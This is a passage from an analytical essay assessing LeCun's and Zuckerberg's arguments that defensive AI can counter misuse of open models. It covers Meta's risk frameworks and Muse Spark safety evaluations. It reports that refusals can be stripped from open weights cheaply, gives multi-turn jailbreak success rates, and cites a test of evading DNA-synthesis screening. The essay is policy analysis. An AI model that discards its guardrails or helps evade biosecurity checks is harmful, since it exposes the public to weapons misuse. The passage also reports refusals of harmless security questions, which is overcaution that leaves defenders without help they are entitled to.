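Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified alongside LeCun, described how else one side could get ahead when both have the same technology. He argued that countries gain more from spreading a technology through their economies than from inventing it, and that America is better at spreading it than China. By his count, 159 American universities met a basic standard for training AI engineers, compared with 29 in China. LeCun told the senators he liked this argument, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing.

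Ding's argument works for rival economies but not for a fraudster, who needs AI for only one job and can start using it in an afternoon. Ding himself was "less convinced" that open source was the best way to reduce harm from powerful models. He thought OpenAI's approach was a good one because it kept ChatGPT on its own servers, where it could set rules for potentially malicious users.

LeCun also thinks terrorists lack the means to do much with open AI. In December 2023 he told WIRED that they would need 2,000 GPUs "somewhere that nobody can detect", along with enough money and talent, as Business Insider reported. That would be a serious obstacle to training a large model, but someone who downloads a trained one needs far fewer chips. LeCun told the Senate that the trained weights are the expensive part and that only large companies could produce them, so when Meta publishes its weights,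 terrorists can get a model they couldn't afford to train.

A shortage of chips would still limit how many copies a terrorist could run. Defenders could therefore run more copies than attackers even if everyone had the same model. Zuckerberg later cited large institutions' greater computing power in his own defence of open source.

LeCun's best reply is that keeping models secret wouldn't preserve a lead either. He told Fridman that breakthroughs spread very quickly, because engineers change jobs and because knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. He said other researchers had reproduced AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing Go, within three months. According to Benzinga's *Here's Why Meta's Chief AI Scientist Is Not Worried About Open Source*, he told WIRED that state-backed groups will get the technology whatever anyone does.

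If competitors can copy any closed model within a few months, keeping it secret gives defenders only a few months' lead. But copying a model takes at least 2,000 GPUs, so only a government or a well-funded laboratory can do it. LeCun's own arguments therefore imply that secrecy would achieve little against China but could achieve a lot against terrorists, unless someone else published an equally good model.

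Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, also wants defenders to stay ahead but would rely more on secrecy. Bengio (2023) urged the Senate to invest in countermeasures, some shared and others classified, against rogue AIs and "AI-equipped bad actors". Several highly secure laboratories would develop these countermeasures under multilateral oversight. If the security held, attackers would stay well behind, but a few institutions would control some very powerful AI, an outcome LeCun fears.

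### Whether a lead is enough

Mouton and colleagues begin their report with the asymmetry between attack and defense that Perrigo asked about. They estimate that a university laboratory could recreate a virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine against it could cost over $1 billion to develop, more than 10,000 times as much.

This ratio doesn't settle the matter, because a large government can spend $1 billion and most terrorists can't spend $100,000. Delay is a harder problem for defenders than cost. Even if their AI designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions while the virus spread. A smarter AI could shorten some of these steps, but the attackers' AI doesn't have to be nearly as smart if it needs to succeed only once.

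LeCun has given one example of defensive AI improving greatly. In the 2023 TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that Facebook's systems had automatically detected about 25% of hate speech five years earlier, and that 95% was "taken down automatically" in the previous year. He credited AI for all of the improvement, though he said the systems were still far from perfect.

If the 95% is a share of the posts that Facebook removed, it doesn't measure how many hateful posts the company missed. AI still clearly helped, but under unusually good conditions. Every post passes through Meta's servers, and the people writing hateful posts mostly had no comparable AI. Meta could also tolerate some mistakes, because a single missed post usually does limited damage.

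### Police, armies and guns

When LeCun compared good AIs to police and armies, Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force that wouldn't exist in a world of open source AI. LeCun replied that people can buy a gun anywhere in the U.S. The police have a legal monopoly on force, he said, but many other people have "insanely powerful weapons".

Perrigo asked whether that was going well. LeCun answered that guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI. He added that catastrophes are easy to imagine, but the important question is whether there is a way for AI to go right.

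LeCun is correct that a state can keep order without disarming everyone. A monopoly on force mainly concerns who may use force lawfully, so the police don't lose it when a citizen buys a rifle. But order in America also depends on limiting what citizens can buy. They generally can't buy new machine guns or guided missiles, and the police can call for more officers and heavier weapons than almost any criminal has. If the best models were openly released, a malicious user would have the most powerful AI available, and the AI police would have nothing stronger.

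The comparison also shows that many people can die even in a society that keeps order. LeCun used guns as an example of a serious danger. A gunman can only harm the people he reaches before someone stops him, whereas an infection can keep spreading after the attacker is dead or under arrest. Police can still save most of the people in a shopping centre if they arrive ten minutes late, but an epidemic may spread for ten weeks before anyone knows it was deliberate.

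It also isn't clear how a good AI would take down a bad one. If a malicious user runs a model on his own computer, the good AI would have to find that computer and break into it, or help the police find him. LeCun speaks of "my" good AI, but we don't let private citizens raid their neighbours' houses, and we would probably want a court to give approval before an AI broke into someone's computer. The comparison with police seems to require a public authority that LeCun doesn't describe.

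### Why LeCun accepts the risk

LeCun's optimism depends partly on his belief that people are fundamentally good. When Fridman expressed this belief, LeCun agreed and said that many "doomers" are doomers because they don't share it. He accepted that some bad people will do bad things but said they wouldn't have "superior technology to the good people".

The fact that most people are good helps when the amount of harm depends on how many people take part. If nearly everyone writes honest emails, filters have a manageable amount of fraud to catch. It is less reassuring when one successful attempt is enough to cause a disaster. If a billion people have an assistant and one in a million of them wants to cause a massacre, there are a thousand such people, and everyone else may not be able to stop every one of them.

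LeCun also considers misuse a smaller danger than the concentration of power through proprietary AI, which he told Fridman was "a much bigger danger than everything else". He argues that if a few companies owned everyone's assistants, they would have enormous influence over what people believe, and he compares this to having only a few newspapers.

LeCun gave practical examples. He said the French government won't accept three companies on America's West Coast controlling what its citizens read. A founder of the Indian company Infosys was funding a version of Llama 2 that works in all 22 of India's official languages. In Senegal, where doctors are scarce, a former colleague wanted to offer medical information in local languages. Each case requires a model that people can adapt without its owner's permission.

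These are strong reasons to publish good models, but they don't apply equally to everything a model can do. An assistant can speak Wolof and explain the symptoms of malaria without being able to help someone make a virus more infectious. A developer could therefore serve most of LeCun's purposes while withholding a few dangerous abilities, if it can separate them from the rest of the model. The developer may not always be able to do this, because the same knowledge can help both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner.

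In his 2023 interview with TIME, LeCun suggested that the benefits of AI might be so great that "you might want to live with those risks". He compared AI to the printing press, which helped people spread misinformation but was overwhelmingly good for society. He expanded the comparison for Fridman, saying the press had helped bring about both the Enlightenment and 200 years of religious conflict in Europe.

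This argument could succeed even if good AI often fails to stop bad AI, provided that the benefits are larger than the damage. It therefore needs some estimate of the damage. In 2023, LeCun expected little because open models had been available for several years without "massive use" for disinformation, cyberattacks or pathogens. That was reasonable evidence about those models, but he had also said that future ones would be able to do much more.

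### The limits he has conceded

LeCun conceded in his written Senate testimony of September 2023 that his case for openness "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced", and he repeated the point at the hearing. He said there was a role for both proprietary and open models, but he didn't say which models should stay closed, or whether the reason would be safety or business.

Meta was also taking precautions with its own models at the time. LeCun told the senators that Meta had shared the weights of its first LLaMA model only with researchers it had vetted, to test what people might use the model for. Before publishing Llama 2, Meta removed the most toxic material from the training data, and a separate team spent thousands of hours trying to make the model misbehave. Hackers at the DEF CON security conference then tried too, and Meta fixed what they found.

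A developer can take all of these measures before release, so they suit open models. They help only if testers find the dangerous behaviour and users can't easily restore it. LeCun said that feedback from the open source community after release was making the models safer, but a malicious user doesn't have to install the safer version.

In March 2024 LeCun conceded on the Lex Fridman Podcast that there had to be "some guardrails" on what models produce, just as there are limits to free speech. One guardrail would require an AI to obey people, and another would forbid it to obey them if this would hurt others. Unlike Andreessen, LeCun explicitly wants an assistant to refuse some of its user's requests.

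LeCun would build these guardrails into a new kind of AI that plans its answers. The system would search for the answer that best performs the user's task, considering only answers that satisfy every guardrail. He told TIME in 2023 that such a system "by construction" couldn't produce an output that broke the rules.

That would be an improvement on today's refusals, which users can often talk a model out of, but it works only while the guardrails remain in place. A malicious user with his own copy could delete the guardrail against hurting others and keep the one that makes the system obey him. Bengio warned in a statement to a forum of American senators that "safe AI can easily be made unsafe". LeCun said, correctly, that developers could put guardrails in open source systems, but he didn't explain how they would stop users from removing them.

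### LeCun's position after leaving Meta

LeCun has since left Meta and is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup that wants to build AI that understands the physical world. He remains unimpressed by language models and told an audience in April that they are "completely helpless" when it comes to the physical world, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

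LeCun's position on misuse has become firmer. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes his speech at the United Nations during its Open Source Week. He said the dangers people fear, such as cybersecurity threats and bioweapon recipes, were "very widely overstated". He compared limiting access to AI for security reasons to limiting the printing press in the 15th century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". He didn't name any kind of model that a developer should withhold, or mention good AI fighting bad AI.

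LeCun gave no figures to support his low estimate of the danger. He relied on the view that language models mostly store knowledge and repeat it when asked, much as he had told TIME two years earlier. But he now allowed two exceptions, coding and mathematics, where he said models can "invent new things a little bit". People use coding to find and exploit flaws in software, so the coding exception covers one of the two dangers he was dismissing. A model that can code could write a new program for each user who wants to break into computers, whereas a printing press can only distribute a manual.

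At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, LeCun accused companies such as Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", as French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported. He considered it arrogant to think that only a few people can control AI. He also said that email had brought spam and scams, and that people had fixed those too.

Filters keep most spam out of inboxes, and LeCun is right that nobody had to ban email. But email fraud is still a large criminal business. The filters also work well partly because big email providers see messages to millions of people and can block a new trick for all of them after a few report it. A handful of companies host and run this defence, which is the arrangement LeCun is trying to avoid for AI.

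LeCun had told the Senate that open release would help keep America ahead of its adversaries. By the time of the VivaTech talk, according to French Tech Journal, Meta had become less open and Chinese labs led in open models. LeCun said that he and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had pressed for the release of Llama 2 in weekly arguments among the company's leaders, and that Zuckerberg had then agreed to publish it.

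LeCun now wants many countries to build an open model together. In Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues at the nonprofit AI Alliance, each partner would train a shared model on its own data and computers. The partners would exchange only the model's parameters, so none would have to hand over its data. Anyone could then adapt the result, and LeCun told the United Nations audience that it could outperform proprietary systems. If it did, malicious users could download the best model the day it was released. Defenders would have no smarter AI to use against them, though they could still run more copies of the same one.

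## Zuckerberg's 2024 letter on open source: large institutions checking small bad actors

Attackers and defenders with the same AI may still differ in how much of it they can run. "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Mark Zuckerberg's open letter of 23 July 2024, bases its answer to misuse on this difference. Meta published the weights of its Llama 3.1 models the same day. TIME reported Meta's claim that the largest, with 405 billion parameters, was the first open model to reach the frontier of AI.

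LeCun had predicted that good people's AI would be smarter than bad people's. Zuckerberg's letter requires only that the good people have more computers.

### Unintentional and intentional harm

Zuckerberg first separates unintentional harm from intentional harm. Unintentional harm includes the gradual influence of AI on the billions of people who will use it and most scenarios in which humanity loses control of an AI. He thinks open models are safer in this respect because more people can examine them and report faults, which he thinks has also made open source software more secure.

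Zuckerberg discusses intentional harm, or misuse, by individuals and small groups separately from misuse by states with vast resources, such as China, because a large institution can overpower a small group but not another large institution.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (2024) that the comparison with software depends on incentives. A server's owner wants to fix a security hole in Linux, the open source operating system, because it endangers him, but a swindler who learns how to remove a model's refusals has no wish to restore them. Mowshowitz also thought the two categories omitted companies that knowingly risk other people's safety for profit without wanting to hurt anyone.

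### The argument from computing power

Zuckerberg's argument about small groups has four steps, the third of which he leaves unstated:

1. If developers publish their models, everyone has access to models of a similar generation.
2. Governments and large institutions have more computing power, or "compute", than small malicious groups.
3. They can therefore run more copies of the same model, or run it for longer on each problem.
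4. This allows them to "check bad actors with less compute".

Zuckerberg's argument requires defenders to have more computing power than attackers, but not better AI. It could therefore work even where attack is easier, unlike the symmetric defence on which Andreessen relies. If defending a bank takes ten times as much computing power as attacking it, a bank with a hundred times the thieves' computing power can still protect itself.

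Zuckerberg had explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024 why he wanted everyone to have similar models. Someone who travelled back a year or two knowing every security hole found since could break into almost any system, he said, and a very intelligent AI might give its owner the same power. He worried most that only an untrustworthy government or company would have such an AI, and he wanted banks, hospitals and governments to strengthen their systems together as AI improved.

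A bank whose AI was two years ahead of the thieves' AI could fix its security flaws before the thieves found them. If both use models of the same generation, the bank has to rely on searching harder for those flaws than the thieves do.

### Finding flaws in software

Searching harder may well be enough to protect software. Suppose again that a program has ten flaws, and that its maker searches it and fixes the flaws found before a thief searches with the same model. This time, each run has a 5% chance of finding any particular flaw.

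If each does ten runs, each has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of finding any given flaw. The thief then has about a 94% chance of finding at least one that the maker missed. If the maker does 100 runs and the thief still does ten, the maker has a chance above 99% of finding each flaw, and the thief's chance of getting in falls to about 2%.

These invented numbers apply only if every run is an independent attempt. A real model might miss the same flaw every time. More runs then wouldn't help the maker or the thief, but the thief might find the flaw without AI.

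A harder problem is that defenders have to divide their computing power. Together they might have a thousand times as much as a criminal gang, but if they split it evenly between 5,000 hospitals, the gang has five times as much as any hospital it attacks. Shared software helps, because its maker can search for flaws once and send the fixes to every hospital. It helps less if a hospital uses old or unusual software, or is slow to install fixes.

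Some countries also have few large institutions to check bad actors. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, told TIME that cyberattacks and disinformation are much more dangerous for countries with "nascent institutions and severe resource constraints". Such a country might have the same Llama model as the United States but far fewer computers and engineers to run it.

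### Attacks that need to succeed only once

Extra computing power helps defenders less when an attacker needs only one success and people can respond only slowly. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that "offense needs only to get lucky once", while defence has to be lucky every time. He added that a virus can kill within days, whereas deploying a treatment can take years.

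Like LeCun's smarter AI, more computing power would mainly speed up vaccine design. If designing a vaccine takes 30 days, and testing, making and distributing it takes 300, a hundred times as much computing power would shorten the response only from 330 days to about 300.

The attackers also don't have to match the government's computing power. If a single desktop computer can run the model well enough to guide them through the laboratory work, the size of the government's data centres doesn't affect whether they succeed. The government could use its computers earlier, for example to check orders for synthetic DNA, but that works only if the attackers leave a trace. A critic wrote in The Hill that Meta gives up "even visibility" into how people use the models it releases.

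Patel raised this problem with Zuckerberg three months before the letter, asking how the existence of open AI would stop someone with a bioweapon. Zuckerberg replied that, at least in software security, a weaker AI would succeed less often against a system protected by a stronger one. When Patel asked whether bioweapons might be different, Zuckerberg said, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that." He thought bioweapons were a reasonable worry and suggested that developers could leave certain knowledge out of a model's training. In the letter, he makes no exception for biology in his claim about computing power.

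He gave a fuller answer two years later, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026). He observed that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because cyberattacks are more profitable. He wanted governments to restrict the production and distribution of dangerous materials and to approve new treatments faster. He wrote that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples began to emerge.

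Both policies could help, because controls on materials make an attack harder and faster approval would shorten the 300 days. But neither depends on the defenders having more computing power. Waiting for the first harmful examples has the same weakness as Andreessen's trial and error.

### How Meta protects its own networks

Zuckerberg cited Meta's use of AI at great scale to protect Facebook and Instagram as evidence that large institutions can check small bad actors. Mowshowitz replied that whatever success Meta has comes from having better tools than its attackers. He asked why Meta would give this advantage away, and why anyone should expect more computing power to be decisive when both sides have the same model.

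Zuckerberg's comments on the podcast support Mowshowitz. He said Meta had fought harmful content "by building AI systems that are smarter than the adversarial ones". He thought hate speech was a fairly easy case because "people aren't getting better at being racist". Governments that try to interfere in elections are a harder case, since they study each technique Meta blocks and return with a new one. Zuckerberg said Meta's AI had to improve faster than theirs, and that Meta was "at least winning that arms race currently".

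This experience is therefore evidence for a lead in quality. A lead in quantity might sometimes produce the same result, because running a model for longer on a hard problem can improve its answer. How much it improves depends on the problem, and Zuckerberg's letter gives no estimate.

By August 2026, Zuckerberg no longer relied on quantity alone. He wrote that defenders would get more intelligence "from the same models" and would in some cases have more advanced models too. He proposed that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so it could repair critical systems before the public release. This partly answers Mowshowitz's objection, although the lead would last only until the release and would protect only the systems the government had repaired by then.

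### The comparison with a search engine

Zuckerberg had a simpler answer for the models of 2024. Developers train models on information that is already on the internet, so he thought the first question should be whether a model can enable more harm than information people can quickly find with Google (a test of uplift).

Meta's researchers applied the test to cyberattacks in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Novices and experts first attempted a simulated hacking challenge with only the internet. They then attempted a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B, and neither group did significantly better. Practice from the first challenge should have helped them in the second, so the lack of improvement is more convincing than it would be if they had used the model first.

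Research on biology pointed to the same conclusion. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the published experiments, including the RAND study that LeCun cited, and found no significant increase in risk in any experiment that compared a model with the internet. One experiment had suggested a danger, but it hadn't made that comparison.

But an AI trained only on public information can still make someone more capable of causing harm. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that a model can combine many sources, explain them to a beginner and mention things he didn't know to ask about. A search engine can't help someone look for a step he has never heard of. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* (2024) judged Zuckerberg's argument sound enough for models that did little more than repeat their training data, but less clearly so for models that could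 reason and carry out complex plans.

Zuckerberg seems to accept that comparing AI models with search results will stop being reassuring. He writes that if individuals can one day use AI to create new kinds of harm, safety will depend on the balance of power. His argument that institutions with more computing power can check bad actors with less is meant for that future.

Meta was already testing Llama 3 for an ability no search engine has. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), its researchers had the model issue commands to one computer to attack another, as in a ransomware attack, with no human choosing the steps. They wrote that a model capable of this "could significantly alter the landscape of cyber threats".

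Critics also asked which version of the model Meta had tested. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, saw no evidence that Meta had checked whether Llama 3.1 could help with biological weapons once someone had removed its guardrails. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said his group could remove the refusals from Llama 3 70B, a smaller model, in minutes for 50 cents.

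Joshua Saxe, who worked on security at Meta, replied to Ladish that Meta had published its security tests, a paper about them and three new guardrails. Anyone could therefore repeat the tests on an altered model. One of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, can block requests for help with cyberattacks, and Meta recommended it to cloud companies that host Llama. The guardrail protects against misuse by those companies' customers, but not by someone who runs the model themselves.

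Mowshowitz was more than 99% sure that Llama 3.1 was safe enough, because other models of about GPT-4's ability had caused no catastrophe. But he objected that Meta's tests would probably have missed a dangerous model, and that Meta couldn't have recalled one.

### States, spies and stolen models

China has a great deal of computing power, so having more of it is not an adequate answer to China. Zuckerberg instead argues that America's advantage is open innovation and that closing its models would not keep them from China. He writes that China is good at espionage and that most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it. He expects that if all models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the best ones, while startups, universities and small businesses would go without.

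Andreessen had made much the same argument about spies a year earlier. Miotti responded that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free".

Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz also quotes, supported the release of Llama 3.1 but rejected this argument for it. He wrote that a government that steals a model keeps it secret, whereas publishing the model gives it to everyone, including malicious non-state users. He also thought companies could protect weights more easily than ideas, because a file of hundreds of gigabytes is hard to steal unnoticed.

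Mowshowitz drew a different conclusion from Zuckerberg's pessimism about keeping models secret. If nobody can keep a model secret, any dangerous model will reach the wrong people soon after it exists. A developer who believed this would have to decide before training a model whether it was too dangerous.

States are also a problem for the argument about small groups, because it assumes that the larger side is the better one. Chaudhry told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that the most authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power. A secret police force usually has far more computing power than the dissidents it hunts, so it would keep its advantage even if both had equal access to models.

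Zuckerberg had been more cautious in April. He told Patel that Meta hadn't committed to releasing everything, and that it would withhold a model if "some qualitative change" in its abilities made release irresponsible. When Patel asked what sort of change he meant, Zuckerberg said it was hard to answer in the abstract, but that he would look for harmful behaviour that Meta couldn't mitigate. The July letter contains no such limit, though Meta became more guarded about open release a year later.

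## Meta's 2025 personal superintelligence memo and its releases since

On 30 July 2025, a year after his letter on open source, Zuckerberg published "Personal Superintelligence", a Meta memo of about 600 words that doesn't mention malicious users. In it he promises everyone an AI that will help them achieve their goals, "experience any adventure" and be a better friend. He wants people to direct this power "towards what they value in their own lives".

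Most people value things like family, health and work, but some want revenge on a former wife or want to start a race war, and they would get the same AI. Zuckerberg may have written "in their own lives" to suggest private aims. But he also promises help to "create what you want to see in the world", which is bound to affect other people.

The danger Zuckerberg describes comes from rival AI companies, whose plans for a centrally directed superintelligence would, he writes, leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output". Here he treats individual users as the people who need protection and doesn't consider that they might harm others.

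Zuckerberg's closest thing to a reason for trusting users is an argument from history. He writes that two hundred years ago 90% of people were farmers, and that as technology freed them from that work, people pursuing their own aspirations produced most of what we call progress. This is plausible as a claim about the total effect of many people's choices. But those people lived under laws, and few of them could do much damage without help from others, much of which a superintelligence would supply.

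Zuckerberg doesn't explain in the memo how people will be defended against misuse. He doesn't claim that the same AI will protect people as effectively as it harms them, or that defenders will have better AI. In his 2024 letter, he argued that institutions with more computing power would check small bad actors. A reader could apply that argument to the memo, but it assumed developers would publish their models so that everyone had similar ones, and the memo makes publication less certain.

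An omission from a 600-word memo is less telling than one from Andreessen's 7,000 words. Still, Zuckerberg found room for farmers and smart glasses.

### What the memo would restrict

Zuckerberg discusses risk in two sentences. He writes that superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta must be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". In the next sentence, he writes that he still thinks a free society requires empowering people "as much as possible". That phrase allows for a limit, but he doesn't say what that limit might be.

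Zuckerberg doesn't explain what the novel concerns are either. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took one to be that AI could become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". Those words come from the memo's next paragraph, where Zuckerberg contrasts his vision with the alternative, so they probably aren't what he meant by safety. He may have been thinking of AI that escapes human control, since he opens the memo by saying that Meta's systems have begun to improve themselves.

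Zuckerberg's 2024 letter gives some reason to think the safety concerns in his 2025 memo were about misuse. In the letter, he argued that openness reduces unintentional harm, which he said included most cases of losing control of an AI. If he still believed this in 2025, his safety reason for keeping a model closed would have to be intentional harm. But he may have changed his mind about loss of control.

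Even if the concession is about misuse, it limits only the form in which Meta releases a model. A poisoner may not need the weights if the hosted assistant will answer his questions. Zuckerberg doesn't say Meta would turn anyone away or forbid any use.

Zuckerberg expects glasses that "see what we see, hear what we hear" to become people's main computers, and such glasses could detect a great deal of misuse. If Meta hosted the AI behind them, it would have a better chance of detecting someone building a bomb than it would through a chatbot that receives only typed questions. It would also be monitoring everyone else who wore the glasses, including in their homes. Zuckerberg presents the glasses purely as a way for the AI to understand its user, and he doesn't discuss how much of this surveillance a free society should accept in return for safety.

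### The earnings call and how reporters read it

Zuckerberg said more about open source the same afternoon, on Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked him whether his thinking had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and a return on its spending. Zuckerberg said it hadn't "particularly changed", because Meta had always published some models and not others.

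Zuckerberg then gave two reasons for keeping more of Meta's models closed. Some were becoming so big that few outsiders could run them, so he wondered whether publishing them was useful or "primarily helping competitors". He also said that real superintelligence would bring "a whole different set of safety concerns", and referred to the memo. He expected Meta to remain a leader in open source.

The remark about competitors is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, in which he wrote that publishing a model "isn't giving away a massive advantage". Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* compares the two. By July 2025 the models were costing Meta far more. On the call, Meta forecast capital spending of $66–72 billion for the year, about $30 billion more than in 2024.

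Several readers thought Zuckerberg was preparing to stop releasing Meta's best models openly. Engadget concluded that he seemed to be "laying the groundwork" for a much less open superintelligence. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025) suggested that Meta might play down open source as a means of individual empowerment. A commentary published by Advisor Perspectives (2025) called the change a "critical pivot" and read the line about being careful as a safety statement that also suited the business. Nolan explained that closing models makes commercial sense because rivals can copy and adapt published ones, but she also recalled Zuckerberg's earlier claim that Meta doesn't depend on selling access to its models.

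The motive affects what Meta would withhold and for how long. A company worried about competitors would keep its largest model private even if the model were harmless, while one worried about misuse would keep even a small model private if it could guide someone through making a dangerous virus. A commercial restriction may also end when the market changes.

### The thresholds in Meta's safety frameworks

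Meta had already written down when it would withhold a model. Its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, set thresholds for misuse in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons (Meta, 2025). In April 2026, Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which also covers loss of control.

| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta can't reduce the risk | Continue development only if safeguards keep the risk acceptable |
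| High | Do not release a model that gives significant uplift; reduce the risk to moderate | Release a model that could "substantially contribute" to an attack only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Release |

Both versions measure risk by what the model could help someone do. In cybersecurity, the outcomes Meta now wants to prevent include a cheap automated break-in that causes mass casualties or large losses, the discovery of serious unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud on a huge scale. For weapons, Meta considers whether small groups with low or moderate skill could make known weapons of medium impact, and whether skilled groups could make the worst known agents or develop new ones.

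The 2026 version is stricter about what triggers the high level. A model "uniquely enables" an attack if it is an essential controlling factor, and "substantially contributes" if it is only a material one. Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* criticised the word "uniquely" for narrowing the 2025 thresholds. An AI that made an attack much easier might not have reached the critical level if a determined group could have carried out the attack without it.

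Meta softened the names of its responses to the higher risk levels, changing "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical change is smaller, because the 2025 version already required Meta to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk and to halt a critical-risk one only until it found adequate safeguards. Under both versions, Meta's own executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

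A stalker who uses AI to find a woman's new address falls outside both frameworks, which cover only catastrophes that people couldn't already cause with existing tools. Meta deals with lesser crimes through its content rules. In the 2025 version, those "existing tools" could have included other companies' AI, so the framework might have stopped covering a danger once a rival's model had created it. The 2026 version excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison, but its definition of an uplift study still gives the control group "existing AI models". If a rival has already published a dangerous model, such a study could find that Meta's equally dangerous one adds nothing.

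Meta also tests safeguards against different attackers depending on the release. It assumes that an attacker can send requests and use the best known jailbreaks if the model is hosted, and can retrain the model if the weights are open. Testing against retraining addresses critics' complaint about Llama 3.1, whose refusals a user could remove cheaply.

The framework gives one numerical example of an acceptable safeguard. On BioTIER, a set of requests whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when the tester uses standard jailbreaks. A model could therefore pass even if jailbreaks worked on 60% of the requests. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried three times would have about a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of succeeding at least once. Meta calls the figures illustrative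 and may raise them for riskier models. They are reasonable only if Meta can detect and block a user after a few attempts, which it can't do when the model runs on the user's own computer.

Unlike the memo, the framework includes a plan for giving defenders a lead. If a model becomes capable enough at hacking, Meta will study whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. It will also consider offering special access to large software makers, widely used open source projects and security firms. Meta hasn't committed to offering this access, and the plan covers only cybersecurity. But special access would give some people a more useful AI than others because of who they are and what they want it for.

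The framework opens by repeating, almost word for word, the memo's sentence about letting people direct AI toward what they "value in their own lives". Most of the 44 pages that follow are about when Meta wouldn't allow this.

### Muse Spark

Meta first applied the new framework to Muse Spark, which it launched on 8 April 2026 as the model behind its Meta AI assistant. Meta kept the weights private, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*.

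Meta's own tests supported that caution. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the model, before safeguards, as likely to reach the high risk level for chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, looking for users who persist with malicious requests, and monitoring behaviour over long periods. With these in place, Meta judged the risk to be moderate or lower.

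Muse Spark refused 98% of the BioTIER requests, compared with 95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 59% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did less well when Meta had another AI adapt its questions over several turns to obtain forbidden content of all kinds. These attacks succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Claude. Outside testers also found a few jailbreaks, most of which Meta fixed before launch.

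One set of results weakens the case for keeping the weights private. Meta tested Muse Spark on steps that usually hold back someone trying to make or use a weapon, and compared it with three open source models identified only by letters. The best of these scored 56.3 on the biological steps, while Muse Spark scored 50.0, and both scored 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark did better on the chemical steps, scoring 66.7 to the other model's 53.3. A malicious user who couldn't get Muse Spark's weights could therefore download something about as useful for much of this work. But releasing the weights would still increase the danger if Muse Spark is stronger on some steps, or if people can combine it with an open source model.

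Meta updated the model on 9 July and began selling access to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) compares the two versions on several tests relevant to misuse.

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses BioTIER requests | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Gives in to jailbreaks (StrongREJECT v2) | 25.2% | 0.5% |
| Solves hacking puzzles (Cybench) | 65.4% | 92.9% |
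| Reproduces known software flaws (CyberGym) | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| Refuses harmless security questions | 11.0% | 5.7% |

The hosted product seems to have become much harder to misuse in three months. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Meta must have changed how it ran or scored StrongREJECT v2 since April, when it reported 44.6% for the first version. The update also refuses fewer harmless security questions, many of which come from defenders.

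Meanwhile, Meta could no longer rule out that the underlying model posed a high cybersecurity risk before safeguards, whereas in April it had rated that risk moderate or lower. This may overstate what Muse Spark 1.1 can do, since it succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts at the most realistic attack scenarios, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5. Under the framework, a model that does well enough on simple hacking puzzles counts as high risk until harder tests show otherwise.

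A similar concern arose in biology. A government could check orders for synthetic DNA, but Muse Spark 1.1 scored 63.2 on a test of evading such checks, up from 54.1. Meta still concluded that the new version created no new kind of biological danger.

These reports offer better evidence about misuse than anything in the memo, and some of it is unflattering to Meta. But Meta chose the tests, set the passing marks and decided how much to publish. It kept some safeguards secret to avoid helping people evade them, which is sensible but means outsiders can't judge whether those safeguards work.

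### Muse Glimmer and the return to open weights

Meta went back to publishing model weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model with a licence that lets people use and alter it freely. Meta compressed the model to under 20 gigabytes so it could run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).

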